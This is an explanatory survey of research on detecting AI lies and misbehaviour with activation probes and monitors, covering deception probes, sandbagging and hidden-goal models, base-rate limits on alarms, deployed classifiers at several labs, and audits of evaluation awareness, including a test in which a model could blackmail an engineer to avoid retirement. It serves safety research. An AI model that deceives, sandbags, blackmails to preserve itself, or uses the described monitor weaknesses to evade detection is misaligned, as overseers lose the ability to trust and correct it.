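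The ratings suggest a more innocent explanation than dishonesty, since a model that was hiding its beliefs should have done badly at rating the answers too. Standard scoring only picks the most likely text. In the same way, someone who completes the saying "an apple a day" isn't lying about medicine, and will give a different answer if asked about the evidence.

The probe might also add information of its own, as flexible probes can when they have enough training examples. This is less of a concern here because some of the vectors needed only a handful of examples, which can't have supplied much information about popular misconceptions.

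The direction might track what people say instead of what the model believes, and this is harder to rule out. It doesn't just track popular opinion, because the false answers in TruthfulQA are the popular ones. But it could track what an encyclopedia would say, and such a direction would work on both school science and popular misconceptions even if the model had no views of its own. Testing this would require questions where the model has good reason to reject the encyclopedia's answer, for example because a document in the prompt corrects it.

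### The 2023 lie detector

Zou and colleagues built an honesty vector by instructing a model to be honest or dishonest, then used the vector for lie detection. On new examples, it identified which instruction the model had received more than 90% of the time. But the researchers built their examples from true statements, so this figure measures how well the vector detects an instruction to lie and provides little evidence about whether it detects actual lies.

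The detector scores a reply by reversing the sign of the honesty scores and adding them up over the middle 20 layers at each token. In one test, the model played a student who had a D− and had thrown away the teacher's gradebook before the grade was entered. Asked what it would tell the teacher, the model answered D−. At that token, it gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, and A and B the rest, so random sampling would have produced a false grade more often than not. When the user added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, the model answered B+, and the detector responded more strongly.

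The detector also fired on the words "say that I did better" in the honest reply, where the model was explaining why it would not lie. Zou and colleagues concluded that the detector responds to thoughts about lying as well as to lies. A monitor with this flaw could raise false alarms when a model helps a novelist write about a con artist. They also found that the detector responded to hallucinations. They considered this a strength, but a hallucination is a lie only if the model knows it is making things up.

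### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried similar probes on more realistic cases in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team reused Zou and colleagues' pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, with simple facts as the replies, and trained a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe had to work from fragments like "The blue whale is the" and couldn't learn whether the statement was true.

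In one test scenario used in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it makes the trade against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. Other scenarios involve deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation (sandbagging) or playing a character with a reason to deceive. GPT-4o labelled the replies as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

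The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. In its best-known result, it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies a reply by its average score. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was evidently too low, so it must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

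These probes also tend to flag fiction and role-play, probably in part because their training labels record whether the *instruction* was deceptive. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the replies made no claim about the fact in question, so none could be a lie, but the probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions. When a model did lie in a game, similar probes didn't consistently score its lies above its honest replies.

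A probe's performance depends heavily on the wording of the instructions used to train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. Across ten test sets, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. On lies about known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and build a probe for it.

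### Other kinds of lie, and newer models

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released *Liars' Bench* in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Its definition of lying depends on what the model believes. Researchers ask the model a question several times without any pressure to lie and treat a consistent answer as its belief, as EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* explains. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

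*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several probes on four of these settings, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic regression trained on other data, at an early and a later layer. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
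|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.14 means that the probe scored a false denial of dangerous knowledge as *more* honest than an honest reply about 86% of the time. The last column shows that a classifier can separate even these lies from honest replies. However, that classifier used activations at a follow-up question about deception, and it may have learned only to recognize denials.

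Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what earlier probes were detecting instead of truth. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answers as more truthful, and the probe based on Zou and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.069. Chat models learn to be honest, so dishonesty and disobedience may produce similar activations.

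They then trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples with system prompts requiring the wrong answer. It scored 1.00 on the obedience test, as expected, since its training data was designed for this purpose. More impressively, when models played characters such as a flat-earther, the probe separated true from false answers under the same character's prompt with an AUROC of 0.976. There may be other, undiscovered confounders. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the characters.

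Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When they prompted the models to lie about trivia, the detectors worked better on more capable models. They then trained Qwen models to lie. One learned to believe that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms.

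Detection was much worse on these trained models. A probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 to 0.52 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so part of the drop came from a threshold that no longer suited the models. The balanced accuracy of a probe trained on answers to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had discarded examples whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief.

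Larger probes with more training data have since done better. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected about 163,000 transcripts and trained probes that can combine activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperformed at mathematics.

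On these models, a simpler method that uses output probabilities instead of activations did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

Fine-tuned lie detectors, like activation probes, can also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to judge whether the models themselves had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, barely better than prompting alone. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting.

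### Whether the labels can be trusted

All of these scores depend on knowing which replies were lies. Smith and colleagues argue that, for three reasons, researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

A model can give false answers without intending to deceive anyone. Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead and fools predators without any idea of what they believe. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be similar. To show that it is trying to mislead Alice, a researcher would have to vary what the model believes about her and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A model may also be playing a part. Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. A researcher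 who had established Gemini's "real" belief in another conversation would label its answers as lies, though they may have been sincere.

Hopkins and colleagues ran into this difficulty when about 25% of their labels changed after GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circular problem. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires a way to detect the lie in the first place. Test sets therefore leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

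How much this matters depends on how a lie detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general may be good enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope requires correct labels.

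Four cases show where the labels become doubtful:

| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Is the model trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: a model playing a guard hides a security breach from "the President" | Within the story | Unclear | Unclear |
| Instructed lying: a model told to lie names the wrong capital city | Yes | Probably | Unclear, since the user may have asked for the lie |
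| Sincere error: a model repeats a mistake from its training data | Yes | No | No |
| Omission: a model recommends a product and deliberately leaves out a known defect | No | No | Yes |

**Role-play.** The guard comes from MASK, the honesty benchmark mentioned earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention, which suggests that it treated the prompt as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question of intent by counting any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie. They reason that users receive the same false information whatever the model's motive. This definition gives clear labels, but a detector that follows them would also flag a villain's lines in a story the user requested.

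Examples of instructed lying are easy to collect, and for simple facts we can be fairly sure what the model believes. But a model can follow an instruction to say something false without trying to fool anyone. In an early version of one Liars' Bench setting, the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user's goal, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

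Detectors trained on such examples may still work on real deception. Smith and colleagues agree, but say that nobody can check without trustworthy examples of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on hidden goals are encouraging, since they trained their probes mostly on artificial falsehoods. However, when their probe did badly on the mathematics model, they argued that the model didn't believe it had a hidden goal in that context. They had some evidence for this, including a rise in AUROC to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but if a poor score can mean that the label is wrong, the test is a less reliable check on the probe.

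A lie detector should not flag sincere errors, but many tests can't show whether it does. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, as did von Klinski and colleagues. This is a sensible way to establish what a model knows, but every false answer in the data then counts as a lie, so a detector that only recognizes false statements could get a perfect score.

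In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues separated lies from errors by treating whatever answer a model gave ten times out of ten as its belief, right or wrong, and counting a different answer under pressure as a lie. Their most flexible probe scored close to the maximum on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, but so did the models' own output probabilities. A capable model's consistent answers are mostly correct, so even this test may contain few sincere errors.

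They also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may lack the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor posing as a free user would not have discovered the goal.

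**Omission.** A detector of knowing falsehoods should not respond to the product recommendation, because everything in it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading true statements from their target. Omissions are also hard to label, because someone has to establish what the model knew and should have mentioned. Moustafa and colleagues left omissions out of their first experiments for a similar reason.

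To get round this, Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and applying a falsehood detector to its answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues do something similar with AI agents that have secret instructions to carry out an extra task. After each step, they insert the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This turns the agent's silence about the task into a false denial, and the best AUROC was 0.987. In a second set of tests, with long episodes, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms. In the product recommendation example, someone would have to think of asking about defects.

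## What reliability an alarm needs, and what deployed monitors achieve

An operator who wants to catch a model's lies or other misbehaviour while the model is running needs a monitor to turn scores into alarms. A monitor consists of a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold. Even a monitor that ranks cases well can raise far more false alarms than anyone could check, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

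### Base rates

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad, and a monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the bad conversations. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are bad, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

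$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Half the alarms are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives

$$f = \frac{\pi t}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.9999} \approx 0.00009$$

So the monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm for every 11,000 harmless conversations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their deception probe at a rate of 1%, which is more than a hundred times higher.

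An operator can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then catch fewer bad cases. A good alarm therefore has to score many bad cases above almost all harmless ones, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. If 5% of harmless cases score higher than every bad case and the other 95% score lower than every bad case, the AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold with a false-positive rate below 5% catches no bad cases.

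A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the first example, a random conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, while a flagged one has about a 1 in 112 chance. A researcher looking for examples of misbehaviour would therefore find them about 89 times as fast by reading flagged conversations instead of random ones. But the monitor would be intolerable if each alarm suspended a user's account.

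### What counts as one case

Researchers often test monitors on single requests, but an operator may pay for false alarms by the task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how much difference this makes. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40.1\%$$

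If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless task with 20 independent checks has a 64.2% chance of at least one false alarm. But checks within one task are rarely independent, since whatever triggers one false alarm may trigger the next. Without that assumption, the chance for ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and testing more single requests will not narrow that range. The operator should instead take the highest score from each harmless task and choose the threshold from those scores.

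A threshold also needs enough harmless tasks behind it. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless tasks. The true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if none of these tasks came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

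The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless tasks. A 10% limit requires 29, and the 0.009% limit from the earlier example requires about 33,000. Even with that many tasks, the operator learns only that false alarms are rare enough, and not whether the monitor catches anything.

Gao tested monitors in four settings, with thresholds fixed before the test. In two of them, the monitors combined activations with features of the text. One recognised high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957, and the other predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request with an AUROC of 0.935. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of their target cases, which is useful but below the 80% that Gao had required in advance.

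The third setting was AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. After an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read such text, monitors used its activations at the next step to predict whether it would follow the planted instructions. Gao ran each case up to ten times. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold for the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

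It didn't raise any false alarms either, so the threshold, which came from other tasks, was too strict for these. A second monitor, which read only the last token, had a threshold that was too lenient. The threshold was set to limit false alarms to 10%, but the monitor raised them in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a number this high would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the two sets of tasks came from the same distribution. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was built on and the data it is used on.

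The zero out of 38 is a reason for concern, but it doesn't reliably show how often such monitors fail. Gao had required at least 40 cases and classes the evidence as insufficient. Counting ten attempts as one case is also stricter than most agents need, because many run a task only once. In the fourth setting, a monitor for a browser agent had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless tasks for choosing one, too few even for the 10% limit.

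Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC was 0.918, below the original's 0.934, but at the threshold for the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This method isn't dependable, because a similar attempt for the 5% limit made the monitor worse.

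### Whether activations add information

Since a language model can monitor text directly, one might ask why anyone would read activations. A simple argument suggests that they have nothing to add. Let $O$ be everything that went into a model's computation, $A$ an activation, and $Y$ whatever the monitor should predict. The activation is a fixed function of the input, $A = f(O)$, and therefore

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

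The left-hand side is the information that $A$ adds about $Y$ for someone who already has $O$, so the best possible input monitor is at least as good as the best possible activation monitor. Gao uses this result to caution against treating a successful probe as proof of access to privileged information or hidden intent.

But nobody has the best possible monitor. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so being told them adds no information in principle, but it saves the work of finding them. Similarly, predicting a model's behaviour perfectly from its input might require simulating the model, a computation the operator has already done. A separate language model used as a monitor also doesn't have the monitored model's weights. And the argument applies only if the text monitor has the complete input. If it can't see the system prompt, for example, activations may contain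 information about it.

Whether activations help in practice therefore depends on the monitor they are compared with. For high-stakes requests, a classifier that used only the wording caught 38% of cases at the threshold for a 5% limit, and Gao raised this to 64% by adding activations. For refusals, the text-based monitor was stronger because it included predictions by a 14-billion-parameter language model, and adding activations raised the share caught from 61% to 72%. On AgentDojo, activations did not improve on a similar text-based monitor.

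In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied whether a monitor needs the activations from the original run or can use those from a similar run. They asked four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether people who had described a conflict online were in the wrong. Each question included a hint from the user. When a model's answer matched the hint, the monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

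The monitor was a set of small trained additions to the model. They switched on only after the model had answered, and could use its stored internal states from the whole conversation. The researchers trained one monitor on the original runs and others on runs in which they had paraphrased the question, pasted the whole conversation into a single message, or added a system prompt.

Depending on the model, the average AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with activations from the original runs, 0.95 to 0.97 with the same words in a different format or under a new system prompt, and 0.87 to 0.91 with paraphrases. The original activations did better than the best alternative in every model, but by at most 0.014.

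The experiment suggests that most of the information a monitor needs is still available when the model processes the same words again in a slightly different form. It doesn't show that text alone would have been enough, because all of these monitors read activations from the model under study. The original run helped more when paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint mattered, and these cases were harder for every monitor. A simple baseline, the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two possible answers, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 overall, but in one model its AUROC was 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest.

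### From short prompts to long ones

The most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial model is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026. The probes check user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with computer code.

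A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones, because the other tokens in a long prompt dilute the attack's scores. Suppose every token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is about −1, almost the same as if there were no attack.

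An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. In a long prompt, the small weights on hundreds of thousands of tokens can add up to more than the large weights on a few.

The researchers tried two main remedies. A MultiMax probe computes several learned scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score in the prompt, and adds these values together. Harmless text can't dilute these maximums, but a longer prompt gives more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident and cause a false alarm. The other design, which the researchers selected for further experiments, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. One stray token has less effect on such an average, while an attack that fills a whole window still produces a high average.

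The table compares these designs with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
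| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The window design largely handled the distribution shift in length, but not the shift to attacks that emerge over several turns of conversation. It still missed a quarter of those attacks, about twice as many as the language model did.

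An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better overall than the window design, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system that automatically searches for better programs, and it found a design about as good as their own.

To choose each threshold, the team weighted the different kinds of mistakes. The false-positive rate on ordinary prompts got ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. The false-positive rate on harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened, got less than half the weight of missed attacks. The window design's weighted error on the test data was 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the simple average and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator with different priorities would choose different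 thresholds and might prefer a different design.

The argument for using probes is their low cost. The model has already computed the activations, so the operator pays only to run the probe, and the best probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the classifier. The researchers say this work informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. At the 0.7% false-positive rate found in testing, however, a million harmless prompts would still produce about 7,000 false alarms.

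### Cascades

A cascade reduces false alarms by adding a second check. In the version for Gemini, the probe has two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. The cascade can beat Flash if the probe correctly classifies some of the prompts outside the thresholds that Flash would get wrong. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the language model doesn't have to read the other 92% of prompts.

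A simpler cascade sends everything the probe flags to a language model. In the example with a million conversations, the language model would read 10,089 of them. If it confirms 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are then right, even though each stage's own false-positive rate is far above 0.009%.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may flag the same harmless requests, such as a penetration tester's, and then more than 1% of the first stage's false alarms will remain after the second. The second stage also can't catch anything the first one missed. An operator should therefore set the first threshold low, accept many false alarms, and regularly check a random sample of the conversations that the probe let through.

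### A probe for long agent sessions

Google's probes examine only the user's input, but an agent that works for hours can do harm at any step. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. At each token, the probe updates a running summary of the session, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token.

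The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. A language model divided each session into passages and labelled them by answering a series of questions about the company's policy. Labelling passages instead of whole sessions teaches the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it.

The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. They counted false alarms by session, as Gao recommends for consequences of this kind. On the test sessions, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions and caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large open model that judged the text of each passage in a single call, caught 72.7% of harmful passages.

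This comparison favours the probe because its training data came from the same sources as the test data and was labelled the same way. The researchers also left out passages for which the labelling procedure gave no clear label, which were probably among the hardest.

Tests on other data show that a fixed threshold's false-positive rate can vary widely with the kind of traffic. At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.09% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 2% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, a rate more than 20 times higher. An operator who tested the probe only on coding sessions would badly underestimate how often it falsely flags security professionals.

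Language models did better than the probe where false alarms matter most, on both coding sessions and single cybersecurity requests. At the same setting, none of the three language models tested raised a false alarm on the coding sessions, although they judged whole sessions instead of monitoring continuously. On the cybersecurity requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three language models ranked requests slightly better at false-positive rates below 10%, the range that matters for an alarm.

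Even the 0.09% false-positive rate for coding sessions is far above the target in the base-rate example. It gives about 900 false alarms per million sessions, so if 100 of those sessions were bad and the probe caught every one, only a tenth of the alarms would be correct. Alfano and colleagues calculate that a monitor with no false alarms in 3,217 sessions could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 0.12%, which is 13 times the target.

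Reading every token in real time also slows the system more than the probe's small size suggests. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the system produced 4.8% less text per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the 4.8% loss to 0.6%, but the operator then needs five processors instead of four.

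### What other laboratories run

Anthropic also uses a probe first and a language model second. Its Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares them with Google's probes. Anthropic's probes use activations from every layer, while Google's use a single middle layer. Anthropic's probes also assess the model's reply together with the user's request. The review describes their results as strong against testers who tried to get past them. It describes cyberattacks as a harder subject, which makes sense because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things.

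Those systems are meant to catch users who misuse a model. Using monitors to catch a model that misbehaves on its own initiative is newer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This order suggests that OpenAI doesn't rely on probes alone to decide what happened.

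Anthropic has begun to run monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools are not yet dependable enough to be the main safeguard. One good reason for caution is that their descriptions contain invented details, so a monitor that acted on every alarming sentence would often act on something false. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about the wider field, describing many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits.

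### When the model changes

A monitor can stop working even if the traffic stays the same, because a probe depends on how a particular version of a model represents things. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of linear probe on two open models from 2024, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals. Duan then changed the models in up to twelve ways and tested the original probes on the changed models' activations.

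Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect refusals. The refusal probes rarely degraded even though one of the updates retrained the models' safety behaviour, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

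A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in the share of cases an alarm catches. For harmful requests, the median loss of AUROC was 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the figures were 0.014 and 12 points. An operator who checks only AUROC after an update could easily conclude that the monitor still works.

Repairing a stale probe may take little work. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved to a different direction instead of disappearing. In a separate test, realigning the activations repaired all 111 damaged cases without new labels. Sometimes, as in the earlier example, resetting the threshold is enough. But the operator has to notice the problem first, which means testing every monitor again after fine-tuning. Larger and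 newer models may also behave differently from the two in this study.

Attackers who look for ways around a monitor, or training that rewards a model for getting low scores from it, can also weaken it.

### Requirements by use

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. The second row of the table uses the example of 100 bad conversations in a million.

| Use of the score | False alarms it can tolerate | What someone has to test |
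|---|---|---|
| Choosing which requests a language model should check | A few per cent of traffic, depending on the cost of each check | How many bad cases score too low to reach the second check |
| Alerting staff | About 0.009% of harmless conversations, if half the alarms should be right | At least 33,000 independent harmless conversations like those in current traffic, and more tests after each model update |
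| Interrupting an agent automatically | Very few per task, however many checks a task involves | The highest score in each harmless task, on tasks as long and varied as real ones |
| Finding transcripts for an auditor to read | Perhaps 99 in every 100 alarms | Whether flagged transcripts contain the problem much more often than random ones |
| Deciding about one person or one incident | No average rate is low enough to settle a single case | Other evidence about that case |

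## Reading and steering in audits and investigations

An audit can make good use of a tool that gives far too many false leads to work as an alarm, because a false lead only takes up some of an auditor's time. Suppose a tool gives an audit team 40 leads about one model, only four of them are right, and each takes half a day to check. The team finds four problems in 20 working days, which is time well spent if ordinary tests would have missed them.

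This tolerance extends only to leads that someone then checks. Auditors usually also have to reach a conclusion, such as that a model has no hidden goal, and a tool that is often wrong can't support that by itself. Missed problems are also harder to deal with than false leads, which checking eliminates, because nothing prompts anyone to look for a problem the tool didn't flag.

### Whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

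Auditors want to know how a model will behave after release, but before release they can only watch it in tests. If the model recognises the tests, it may behave better in them than it will later. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. A model that declines may be well behaved, or it may have recognised that Kyle is fictional.

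Steering can help tell these apart. The auditor weakens the model's representation of being tested and runs the test again. If the model now blackmails Kyle more often, its restraint probably depended in part on recognising the test. Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this in their 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses as its main example.

Anthropic did something similar before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The auditors took the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added or subtracted this vector at every layer, using strengths up to 0.1, where a strength of 1 would make the vector as long as an average activation at the middle layer. The model generally stayed coherent at 0.1.

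Auditors need to compare this kind of steering with steering along random vectors, because any disturbance might make a model misbehave more. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 200 runs without steering, in 15 when the auditor steers against awareness, and in 6 with random vectors of the same strength. The effect specific to awareness is then about 9 runs in 200, or 4.5 percentage points, rather than the 7 points suggested by comparison with the unsteered model.

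Even that figure may be too high. Telling a model that it is being tested could make it more careful in general, in which case subtracting the vector removes some ordinary care along with the awareness of being tested. The steered model might then behave worse than it ever would with real users. If steering doesn't change behaviour, the auditor still has to establish that it reduced the awareness, which requires a way to read it.

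### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Evaluation awareness is easiest to detect when the model writes that it is probably being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness using natural language autoencoders, the paired models that translate activations into text and back. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

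To measure this across many transcripts, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each, used the autoencoder to describe the activations at those tokens, and asked a language model whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

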